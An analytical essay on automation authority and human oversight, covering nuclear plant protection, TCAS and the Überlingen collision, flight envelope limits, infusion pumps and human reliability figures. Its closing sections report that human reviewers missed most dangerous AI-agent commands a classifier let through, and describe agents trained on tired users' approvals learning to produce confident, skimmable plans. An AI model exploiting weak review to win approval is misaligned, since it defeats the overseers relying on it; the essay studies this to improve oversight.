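Engineers build some safety systems to prevail when a person disagrees with them. The person may be trained, alert and sitting at the controls, and still be unable to stop the machine or have a duty to obey it. (EASA's Level 3B is a different case, since it has no user to overrule.) The argument for this arrangement has four premises:

- Urgency: someone or something must act before a person could work out the answer.
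- Sensing: on this one question, the machine has better information than the person.
- Known error: people tend to make a particular mistake in this situation, and engineers can predict it.
- Cheap mistakes: an intervention that turns out to be unnecessary does little harm.

Whether the machine should have priority depends on how often it is right when it disagrees with the human, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the machine is right in a share *q* of disagreements, the harm is *L* if the human wins when the machine is right, and the harm is *N* if the machine wins when the human is right. Machine priority then does less harm if *qL* > (1 − *q*)*N*. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, the machine needs to be right in only about one disagreement in 10,000. But if a wrong intervention can destroy the aircraft, *L* and *N* are about equal, and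 the machine has to be right more than half the time.

An automatic system that is right on 99.9% of flights could still be wrong in most of its disagreements with pilots, if pilots object mainly when they can see that it has made a mistake. Its overall accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whether it should outrank the pilot.

### Emergency cooling at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The protection system shut the reactor down within seconds. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had been sent a signal to open. When the light went out, the operators believed the valve was shut,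 but cooling water was escaping through it.

After about two minutes the pressure had fallen far enough to start the emergency pumps automatically. They pushed roughly 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor system. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser. They had learned in training never to let that tank fill completely, because it needs a cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. Within about two and a half minutes they switched off one pump and throttled the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

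In fact the reactor was losing water, and steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing the remaining water up into the pressuriser. The leak lasted more than two hours, until someone closed a backup valve. About half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The known-error premise fits Three Mile Island well. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, had also cut back emergency cooling while a relief valve was stuck open. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in early 1978 that operators needed new instructions, but the warning never reached the Three Mile Island crew.

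Urgency explains this case less well, because the core did not begin to melt until more than an hour and a half after the operators cut the water flow. They had time to think, but they kept to the wrong explanation of what was happening. They could see the same falling pressure that the automatic system detected, but the system followed a better rule, which was to add water whenever pressure was low.

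An unnecessary injection can cause damage too. In an intact cooling system, it can fill the pressuriser and force water out through the relief valves, which may then stick open. If the pressure is high, the cold water can also crack a reactor vessel whose steel has become brittle with age. Operators therefore have to be able to stop the pumps at some point.

The NRC sent nine bulletins to operating plants between April and July 1979, according to NRC's *Task II.K*. In an early one, for plants of the Three Mile Island type, the NRC told operators to keep the high-pressure pumps running for at least 20 minutes and until the coolant was at least 50°F (28°C) below boiling, unless other emergency pumps had taken over. Operators could still turn the pumps off manually, but a pressuriser that looked full was no longer a sufficient reason to do so.

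### Protective actions that run to completion

US rules also require that a protective action, once started, goes to completion. The requirement comes from engineering standards set by the IEEE, a professional body. *Amendment to SECY-98-294* (Travers, 1999) set out the rule that made one of these standards, IEEE 603, mandatory for new plants. Existing plants could keep using its predecessor, IEEE 279, which already counted "completion" as part of a protective function.

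According to the NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), its reviewers look for a "seal-in" feature, which makes a protective action run to completion once it starts. For example, low pressure may start the emergency pumps, and the water they add then brings the pressure back above the trigger point. Without a seal-in, the pumps would stop, the pressure would drop and the cycle would begin again. A seal-in latches the start signal so that the pumps keep running. The AEC wanted the same for protective actions started by hand, so that an operator can't leave one half done by letting go of the switch.

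A seal-in would probably not have saved the reactor at Three Mile Island, because IEEE 603 lets operators intervene deliberately, and the crew there did so. The rule is most effective when the protective action is quick. Control rods drop into the core within a few seconds, too fast for anyone to interrupt, but emergency cooling may run for hours, which gives a crew with a mistaken theory plenty of opportunities to stop it.

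Operators can also use a bypass to prevent a protective action from starting. They need one, for example, when they cool a reactor down for refuelling, because they deliberately lower the pressure, which would otherwise start the emergency pumps. The crew could forget to remove the bypass when the plant starts up again, so the system must remove it automatically once conditions call for protection. The NRC gives the operator "no role in such removal".

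For maintenance bypasses, the guidance accepts a rule that only qualified staff may reach the controls, with the control-room operator's permission. The cabinet doors typically have locks or alarms as well. The control room must also show which protection is out of service. At Three Mile Island, closed valves blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators for the first eight minutes of the accident, and a maintenance tag hung over one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. NRC's *Task I.D* later mentioned misaligned valves as an error that a well-designed status display could help eliminate.

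Together these rules give operators more authority to start a protective action than to stop one. Anyone at the controls can start one, and a computer failure must not prevent them from doing so. Stopping or blocking one requires permission, a stated condition or a deliberate extra step. This seems better than full human control or none, because an unnecessary shutdown costs the company money, while failing to shut down when necessary can destroy the reactor.

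### The collision at Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will meet the airliner. It first gives a traffic advisory, a warning to look out for another aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The air traffic controller gives instructions separately and, in 2002, could not see these advisories.

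On the night of 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone, while a colleague rested, and noticed the conflict late. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

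| Time (UTC) | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller begins instructing the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | Advisory: "descend, descend" | Advisory: "climb, climb", as the pilot flying pushes the nose down |
| 21:34:58 | Pilot disconnects the autopilot and starts to descend | |
| 21:34:59 | | Copilot points out the climb advisory; the pilot in command replies, "He is guiding us down" |
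| 21:35:02 | | Pilot flying pulls back, and the descent stops steepening |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:05 | | Pilot flying pushes forward again |
| 21:35:10 | Advisory: "increase descent" | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports the TCAS descent to Zurich | |
| 21:35:24 | | Advisory: "increase climb"; the copilot objects again |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

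All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds between the climb advisory and the collision, and the pilot flying hesitated for three of those seconds. The copilot who objected sat behind the other pilots and had no official function on that flight.

TCAS is better placed than the controller to direct the crew here, because time is short and its sensing is better. When the controller repeated his instruction, he said the other aircraft was at two o'clock, to the right of the Tupolev, when it was actually on the left. TCAS also reassesses an encounter every second, which is faster than a radar picture refreshes.

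But a priority rule could help even if the machine was no better than the controller. If the Boeing's pilots had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. If the Tupolev's pilots had climbed, the aircraft would also have moved apart. The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Either authority could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it.

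The rules at the time did not settle which to follow. The BFU found them incomplete and partly contradictory and listed this as a systemic cause, along with the practice of leaving one controller on duty at night. Every pilot on the Tupolev had received TCAS training, but none had practised realistic whole-crew scenarios in a simulator.

As with Davis-Besse, a similar incident had come before the accident. On 31 January 2001 a trainee controller in Japan confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend instead of a DC-10. TCAS then issued a climb advisory to the 747 and a descend advisory to the DC-10. The captain of the 747 had already reduced power and thought a climb would be risky, so he kept descending, and the two aircraft descended towards each other. He avoided the DC-10 at the last moment with a violent manoeuvre that injured about 100 people. Japanese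 investigators published their final report in July 2002, days after the collision at Überlingen.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even if it contradicts the controller, and must never manoeuvre the opposite way. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reminds its members that pilots must also notify the controller when an advisory takes them off their clearance. The controller then stops giving them instructions that would change their path until the conflict is over. The pilot may still refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, for instance by causing a stall. TCAS therefore outranks the controller almost completely, but it outranks the pilot only on the direction of the manoeuvre.

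### How often pilots follow the advisory

This kind of machine priority depends on a person carrying out the instruction. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, checked how often pilots do so. They used 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of the continent and found 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could score only 1,032 of these, because the others imposed speed limits that the recordings did not include.

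Their stricter method compared each aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed that the advisory required. After experts objected, they added a second method, which gives the pilot five seconds to react and then expects a normal rate of acceleration:

| Response after 8 seconds | Stricter method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
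| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The large gap between the 34% and 1% figures is mostly due to how the two methods define an opposite response. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet a minute when TCAS issues an advisory to level off. A pilot who responds exactly as the standard assumes will still be climbing at about 1,050 feet a minute eight seconds later. The stricter method can count that as an opposite response, although the pilot is doing what the advisory requires. The second method counts a response as opposite only if the pilot has changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, IFALPA and IFATCA, the international federations of pilots and controllers, called the trend alarming and cited the 34% figure. The 1% figure is a fairer estimate of how often pilots do what the Tupolev's crew did. IATA now recommends the second method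 to airlines.

Overall compliance was still low. For advisories to climb or descend, which usually demand the largest change, only about 24% of pilots complied under the stricter method and 31% under the second. The second method also found that almost a quarter didn't respond at all. The radar system processed positions every four seconds and received advisories without a time stamp, so the timing in an eight-second test could be wrong by several seconds. The recordings also don't show why a pilot didn't comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged it safe. But compliance was also poor at high altitude, where aircraft close on each other faster and pilots have less chance of seeing one another in time.

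Michalski and Drozdowski also compared how far apart the aircraft passed. After climb advisories, pilots who went the opposite way passed 268 feet from the other aircraft on average, against 643 feet for the only flight that complied. The comparison for descend advisories rests on six flights, and for one kind of level-off advisory the opposite responses had the widest gap. The logic of TCAS is therefore a better reason to obey it than these numbers are.

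One likely reason for weak compliance is that many advisories are unnecessary. About 65% of those in the study were instructions to level off. These typically arise when an aircraft is climbing fast towards its assigned height and another is cruising 1,000 feet above that height. The pilot knows that the climb is about to end, but TCAS projects the current path and predicts a collision. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, two such routine patterns produced more than half of all European advisories. The human has the better information here, so the sensing premise fails. Each unnecessary advisory does little harm by itself, but it makes crews more likely to think they can delay responding to the next one.

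### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus dealt with the routine level-offs by giving the autopilot access to the traffic advisory. If an advisory comes when the aircraft is close to its assigned height, the autopilot slows the climb early, and TCAS no longer projects a collision. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes this function and a second one, which flies the resolution advisory itself:

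1. A traffic advisory arms the autopilot's TCAS mode.
2. A resolution advisory engages it, and the autopilot flies a vertical speed just inside the range that TCAS requires.
3. When the conflict is over, the autopilot returns the aircraft towards its assigned height.

When TCAS is coupled to the autopilot, the aircraft climbs or descends as advised even if a startled pilot does nothing, whereas an older aircraft would not. The pilot can still disconnect the autopilot at any time and fly the advisory by hand. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from a European research programme, supports the coupling because pilots often don't respond to advisories as the designers of TCAS expected.

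Pilots accepted automatic avoidance manoeuvres on conditions. In *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014), IFALPA asked for a warning before any automatic manoeuvre, a way to disengage the autopilot before or during it, and no automatic manoeuvres below 1,500 feet. In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by its A350s and A380s, Airbus found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. This is stronger evidence that pilots trust the function than that it works well, and it comes from the company that sells the function. In 2021 only just over 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had it switched on, although many of the others needed only activation.

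Neither a priority rule nor an autopilot helps if the crew has left TCAS in the mode that gives only traffic advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski examined two weeks of recordings and found that 696 of about 122,000 flights were in this mode for five minutes or more at cruising altitudes. They think most of those crews had chosen it by mistake and may not have noticed, because the screen still shows surrounding traffic. Aviation could adopt the nuclear industry's requirement that an inoperative protection be obvious.

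### Hard and soft limits in flight

A modern airliner's flight computers can also restrict what the pilot does with the controls, to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it flies safely. A hard limit prevents the pilot from leaving the envelope. A soft limit makes the controls heavier near the edge, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can still go past it.

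Airbus mostly chose hard limits. In normal operation, a pilot who holds the sidestick fully back gets the steepest climb the wing can sustain without stalling, and one who holds it fully to the side gets at most 67 degrees of bank. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can overpower it.

The best argument for hard limits comes from an aircraft about to hit a mountain. The pilot needs the maximum climb immediately, and a hard limit lets them pull back on the controls without having to feel for the edge of a stall while frightened. All four premises hold reasonably well here, since stalling is a common and predictable error and the aircraft can measure its own angle to the air better than a person can.

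Supporters of soft limits often cite China Airlines flight 006. In 1985 this Boeing 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew pulled out of the dive at around 5 g, twice the 2.5 g that designers normally treat as the limit in service. The aircraft was badly bent, but everyone survived. A 2.5 g limit might have kept the crew from recovering before they hit the sea, although computers with hard limits would probably have stopped the 747 from rolling over in the first place. A single recovery is weak evidence for a design used on millions of flights, but it does show that a limit chosen to protect the structure can be the wrong one when the aircraft would otherwise crash.

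### Dose limits in infusion pumps

Hospital infusion pumps also use soft and hard limits. Pharmacists load the pump with a drug library, which lists the expected dose range for each drug. If a nurse enters a dose above a soft limit, the pump shows a warning, but the nurse can confirm the dose and continue. If the dose is above a hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse enters a different dose.

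Designers make infusion pumps refuse some doses to catch typing errors. If a nurse means to enter 5.0 milligrams of morphine an hour but enters 50, the dose is ten times too high, and refusing it is right for nearly every patient. Designers can let the pump refuse only because a refusal usually leaves time to check the prescription.

However, the pump's software only compares the programmed rate with a list of limits and has no information about the patient. Doctors treat some heart-drug poisonings with 1 to 10 units of insulin per kilogram of body weight an hour, at least ten times an ordinary rate. A 70-kilogram patient would need 70 units an hour or more, so a hard limit of 30 would block a treatment that may save the patient's life. A careful hospital gives this treatment its own entry in the library, with its own limits, so that the pump doesn't block it in an emergency.

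Nurses can often get around a hard limit by programming the pump without the drug library. In a 2005 trial in an American heart-surgery unit, Rothschild and colleagues found that staff did this in about a quarter of infusions, and that switching on the dose warnings produced no measurable fall in serious medication errors. A hard limit can therefore protect patients less than a warning would, because a nurse who bypasses the library also loses its warnings.

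### When the machine is wrong

The strongest objection to machine priority comes from flights on which the computers acted to protect the aircraft from a danger that did not exist. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief false readings of the angle of attack. The flight computers should have filtered these out, but a software flaw let some through. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pitched the nose down. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. At least 119 people were injured, 12 seriously, many because they hit the ceiling.

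The premises failed together on that flight. The captain, who could see that the aircraft was flying level, had better information than the machine, and the needless intervention was dangerous. The same was true of MCAS on the 737 MAX, which stayed active when pilots pulled back on the column. When one false signal can both start an intervention and make it dangerous, the designer cannot assume that *N* is small.

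An automatic system can cause harm by blocking an action its operator has commanded. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain with a tailwind, touching down on one wheel assembly about nine seconds before the other. The software required weight on both before it would allow reverse thrust, so the pilots' command had no effect until much of the runway was behind them. The aircraft ran off the end and two people died. The designers had a good reason for the lock, because reverse thrust in flight can be catastrophic. Two years earlier a thrust reverser had opened in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. But the lock's test for whether the aircraft had landed was not reliable enough when one wheel assembly touched down well before the other.

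More sensors don't always solve this, because several can fail for the same reason (a common-cause failure). In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same position shortly after takeoff from Bilbao. The computers used the two readings that agreed and rejected the third, which was correct. As the aircraft levelled off at 31,000 feet, the computers pushed the nose down, and it lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent by pulling back. They had to keep pulling until, after consulting engineers on the ground, they switched off part of the air data system, which removed the protection.

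The following month EASA issued an emergency directive for crews of these aircraft to switch off two of the air data units if the same thing happened. The hard limit stayed, but pilots now had a written procedure for disabling it and no longer had to work one out in flight.

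## How much safety a human role can be counted on to add

EASA's directive relied on pilots to recognise that two sensors had frozen and to switch off the right units in time. Engineers who leave such a task to people must decide how much protection to expect from them. A measure's safety credit is the risk reduction that a safety analysis may assume from it, whether the measure is human or mechanical.

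Suppose an automatic shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands, and an operator with a manual switch backs it up. If analysts assume that she fails once in 100 attempts, they will calculate that both fail together once in 100,000 demands. If she actually fails half the time, both fail once in 2,000 demands, which is 50 times as often as calculated.

The nuclear industry has unusually detailed guidance on when a safety analysis can count on a manual action. NRC (2016) tells its reviewers that a company should first demonstrate that the action is feasible and reliable, and that crews will keep the ability to perform it for as long as the analysis depends on it. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, which deals with fires, distinguishes the two terms. An action is feasible if an operator succeeds within the available time in one attempt out of three,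 but to count as reliable it has to succeed at a high rate with different crews and under somewhat varying conditions.

### The time test

The basic test is an inequality:

time available > time to detect + diagnose + decide + act + margin

The time available runs from the first cue, such as an alarm, to the moment damage would occur if nobody acted. Engineers calculate it from the physics of the plant. They estimate the time required by dividing the job into small steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, finding the right procedure, checking a valve and starting a pump.

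For example, suppose a software fault stops the emergency water supply from starting, and the crew has 40 minutes to start it by hand. Detecting the problem takes two minutes, diagnosing it nine, choosing the procedure four and carrying it out five, for a total of 20. One method the NRC accepts for setting the margin is to add the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. If the worst such mistake is opening the wrong valve, and the crew needs eight minutes to notice and correct it, the total is 28 minutes, which fits within the 40 available, so the action passes. If only 25 minutes were available, a crew that made no mistakes would still succeed, but the company could not claim credit for the action.

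The estimate must also assume realistic conditions. It can rely only on alarms, displays and controls that would still work during the event, and it must assume the smallest crew that the plant's licence allows. If the job needs more people, the estimate must include the time to call them in. When an operator has to leave the control room during a fire, the margin must also cover obstacles that drills rarely reproduce. The NRC's examples include locked doors, stiff handwheels, smoke, water on the floor and fire hoses in the way.

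The American Nuclear Society (ANS) has long published criteria for operator response times. *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) used time tests to determine whether an operator could do a task or the designers had to automate it. *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) set minimum intervals that a design must give operators before the safety analysis can count on them to act, partly to avoid overburdening them. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers validating and tracking the times. The NRC accepts the 1994 method for dividing up a task, but warns that its intervals may be inaccurate for digital control rooms because ANS validated them on analog controls.

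### Proving it on a simulator

An estimate on paper earns no final credit. The NRC expects the plant's own crews to perform the action in real time on a simulator that closely reproduces their control room. For a software fault, the trials should include a range of failures, including failures of the displays. (Boeing's tests for the 737 MAX, which left out the alarms that a failed sensor sets off, would have fallen short of this.)

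The action passes only if the crews' average time is no longer than the estimate and every crew's time, plus the margin, is shorter than the time available. Suppose the five crews in the example above take 14, 16, 17, 18 and 33 minutes. Their average is 19.6 minutes, just under the estimate of 20. But the slowest crew's 33 minutes plus the eight-minute margin comes to 41, so the action fails. The rule is sensible because the accident may happen on the slowest crew's shift.

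The gap between time available and time required is also under 30 minutes in this example, so NRC staff would examine the case more closely. At the design stage, they expect such a tight estimate to be checked by at least two methods and by people who did not make it. After approval, the plant must monitor whether crews can still do the job, but it does not have to repeat the full trials or send the monitoring results to the NRC.

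Earlier guidance allowed credit for manual action against a software fault only if the plant needed no protective action for the first 30 minutes. NRC (2008) let companies claim credit for faster actions that they could prove, and required a different automatic system where they could not. The NRC adopted a version of this as Appendix 18-A of its review plan in 2014, then replaced it in 2016 with guidance on all credited manual actions. Where companies cannot prove an action, the 2016 guidance says only that "automation should be considered".

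These positions are guidance for the NRC's own reviewers. When the NRC announced the appendix in *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014), it said it did not intend to impose them on existing licences. An older plant may therefore still rely on manual actions that no crew has demonstrated in this way.

### Credit that plants had not earned

Companies have a reason to overstate how much safety human operators add, since a new procedure costs far less than new equipment. NRC's *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (1997) reported a recent increase in plants counting on operator actions in place of automatic ones, often without thinking enough about how people perform.

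One was Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey. After a pipe break, the emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs low, the crew has to switch the pumps to water collected inside the containment building. At Salem some valves moved automatically, but operators had to do more than ten steps by hand. In 1996 the company rewrote the procedure and cut the operators' time to an assumed 11.3 minutes after a small break.

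The NRC found too little evidence for this in the worst case, when a valve that should close automatically stays open. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the crew trials had left out the extra steps it would require. The company had also ignored mistakes operators might plausibly make.

At the Prairie Island nuclear plant in Minnesota, operators might not have had enough time to act. A 1995 test showed that an emergency intake line could not supply as much river water as the plant's safety analysis assumed after an earthquake. The company planned for operators to shut off less important uses of water. It assumed they would have time because a canal not designed to withstand earthquakes would survive for at least an hour. The NRC took enforcement action. If the canal had collapsed, the plan would have failed even with operators as quick as the company expected.

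Fire protection had a similar problem. Plants are supposed to separate duplicate safety equipment with fire barriers or distance, but many planned instead to send someone to operate equipment by hand during a fire. An industry representative told the NRC that unapproved manual actions had become common.

### How often people fail

A crew that passes every simulator trial may still fail in a real accident, so risk analysts also estimate a human error probability, the share of attempts in which a person fails at a task. NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, a page on an issue known as B-17, contains a well-known set of such figures. NRC staff used them in 1982 to judge whether it was worth automating more of the operators' work:

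| Who or what acts | Assumed failures |
|---|---|
| Automatic safety controls | 1 in 10,000 demands |
| Trained operators, under high stress soon after an accident begins | 1 in 100 demands |
| Trained operators, later and under less stress | 1 in 1,000 demands |

These were assumptions, and the staff called the uncertainties in their analysis "very large". They thought a more specific study could change the balance of costs and benefits by a factor of ten to 100 in either direction. The NRC eventually closed the issue without new requirements because plants by then had better simulators, better training, and procedures that tell a crew how to respond to what the instruments show without first working out which accident is happening. A crew with such procedures may well do better than 1 in 100, but we can't tell from the 1982 figures by how much.

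Later methods adjust the estimated rate of human error to the situation. SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC in 2005, starts from 1 failure in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action, then multiplies these by factors for conditions such as stress, complexity and poor displays. Extreme stress multiplies the probability by five, and barely adequate time for diagnosis multiplies it by ten. When both conditions apply, the estimated chance that an operator with the same training will misdiagnose the fault rises from 1% to 50%.

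*The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) describes the NRC's newer general method. It separates the probability of running out of time, *P*t, from the probability of making a mistake with enough time, *P*c. The total probability is 1 − (1 − *P*t)(1 − *P*c).

Suppose the time crews take to start the emergency water is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of five, and crews have a 1% chance of making an uncorrected mistake. If they have 30 minutes, they run out of time in about 2.3% of cases, for a total failure rate of about 3.3%. With 40 minutes they almost never run out of time, but the total failure rate only falls to about 1%. After a certain point, more time doesn't help a crew that has misunderstood the problem, as the operators at Three Mile Island had.

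The NRC has collected the evidence for this method in 27 tables covering influences on performance, task times and recovery from errors. This is clearly better than assuming a single number, but severe accidents are so rare that much of the evidence has to come from simulators and other kinds of work.

Chemical plants and refineries use a cruder rule. Under the international standard IEC 61511, a company may claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from a protection layer in its ordinary control system. That limit covers an alarm from this system and the operator's response to it, so the company has to assume that they fail at least one in ten times they are needed, however good the operator is. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide to alarm systems, allows a better figure only if the company builds the alarm to the standard of a safety system, and even then advises against claiming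 a failure rate below 1 in 100.

Suppose a tank would overflow once a year without protection, and the company's target is once in 1,000 years. An ordinary alarm and an operator are counted as reducing this to once in ten years, so equipment has to provide the remaining factor of 100. This tenfold cap probably undervalues some excellent operators, but it prevents a company from meeting its target by adding a few lines to an operator's job description.

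### What a second checker adds

Organisations often respond to human error by adding another human. If two checkers each miss 1 error in 100, both will miss only 1 in 10,000 if the second is no more likely than usual to miss an error that the first has missed. Two stadium guards who look at the same blurred photograph don't meet that condition, because the blur makes both of them more likely to miss the same error.

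The standard way to correct for this comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) described it in draft form, and the final version followed in 1983. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that the second person fails after the first has failed. In the table, *N* is the second person's ordinary failure rate, here 1 in 100.

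| Dependence | Formula | Second checker misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 198 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

With high dependence, the second checker only about halves the number of missed errors. Making that checker more skilled hardly helps, because the chance of missing an error the first checker missed is (1 + *N*)/2, where *N* is the second checker's miss rate when working independently, and this can never fall below one half. A less careful colleague who misses 1 error in 20, but works independently, would reduce the share of errors that both checkers miss to 1 in 2,000, about a tenth of the rate under high dependence. A manager with money for one improvement should therefore probably spend it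 on giving the second checker separate evidence and hiding the first checker's answer.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. Yang and Park point out that the handbook assigned its degrees of dependence without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have kept using the equations unchanged. In a newer approach, Tetter, Gunter and Presley (2021) examine how the first failure changes the situation in which people perform the next task. For example, a crew that has misread a gauge may carry the wrong explanation into every later step. Some analysts also set a fixed minimum for the calculated failure rate of a series of human actions, but they haven't agreed on its value.

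The principle that human failures should not be treated as independent is much older than the percentages and safer to rely on. According to Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, even the first big American reactor safety study, from 1975, followed it.

A person and a machine can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, the classifier missed about 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only six of those. They missed about 95% of this group, compared with 86% of dangerous commands overall, though the size of the difference is uncertain because there were only six refusals. Still, adding the human to the classifier would have reduced the number of dangerous commands that got through only from about 116 to 110.

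### Losing practice as the machine improves

All these figures assume that a person's ability stays the same, but automation can reduce it. In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. The operator has to watch a system that rarely fails, although vigilance research suggests that even a motivated person cannot watch an almost unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. When the system does fail, the operator has to take over, typically in an unusual situation, using skills they have had little chance to practise.

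Bainbridge also thought the first operators of an automated plant might hide the problem, because they had learned their skills by controlling the process manually and their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automation, which needs human help least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The NRC also warns that too little work can make operators in highly automated plants inattentive, so that they delay or overlook tasks.

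Better automation can still make the whole system safer. Suppose a machine handles 10,000 demands a year and fails in 1 of 100, so the operator takes over 100 times a year. She fails in 1 of 100 takeovers, so one demand in 10,000 ends badly. Engineers then improve the machine until it fails once in 10,000 demands. She now takes over about once a year and, out of practice, fails one time in five. One demand in 50,000 now ends badly, a fifth of the earlier rate. But if analysts kept using her old failure rate, they would estimate one in a million, which is 20 times too optimistic.

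The size of the loss in that example is invented. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) is a rare attempt to measure one. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that points out possible growths while a doctor examines the bowel. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

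If the AI broke down, a hospital that expected its doctors to match their old detection rate would therefore overestimate them considerably. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed too. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period. Perhaps their skills had declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, but a change in workload or patients would explain this result at least as well. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The study gives good reason to test for skill loss elsewhere, but it can't reliably show how large the loss is.

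Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that people who delegate their work lose practice in the skills they need to check it, or never learn those skills. A programmer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language has little basis for judging the result. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If a company trains its next agent on those approvals, the agent learns to produce more such plans, and users review them even less carefully.

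This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts and research on other AI tools. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how quickly people lose their skills or how much of those skills regular practice would preserve. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Pilots and reactor operators already train in simulators for emergencies they may never meet at work.

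### What AI rules require

No major AI rule yet requires a demonstration comparable to the NRC's. The EU AI Act comes fairly close, since Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk system to document an assessment of the human oversight measures needed under Article 14. But the Act does not require a time test or a trial with the people who will do the job, and it sets no limit on how often they may fail. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can. The FDA's study requirement for automated insulin controllers is closer to a demonstration, but it applies to one type of medical device.

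A provider can therefore list a human reviewer as a safeguard without stating how much safety the reviewer adds, which may be very little. Anthropic's testers let 86% of the dangerous commands through, so they reduced the risk by a factor of only about 1.16. A refinery may claim a factor of ten for an ordinary alarm and its operator.

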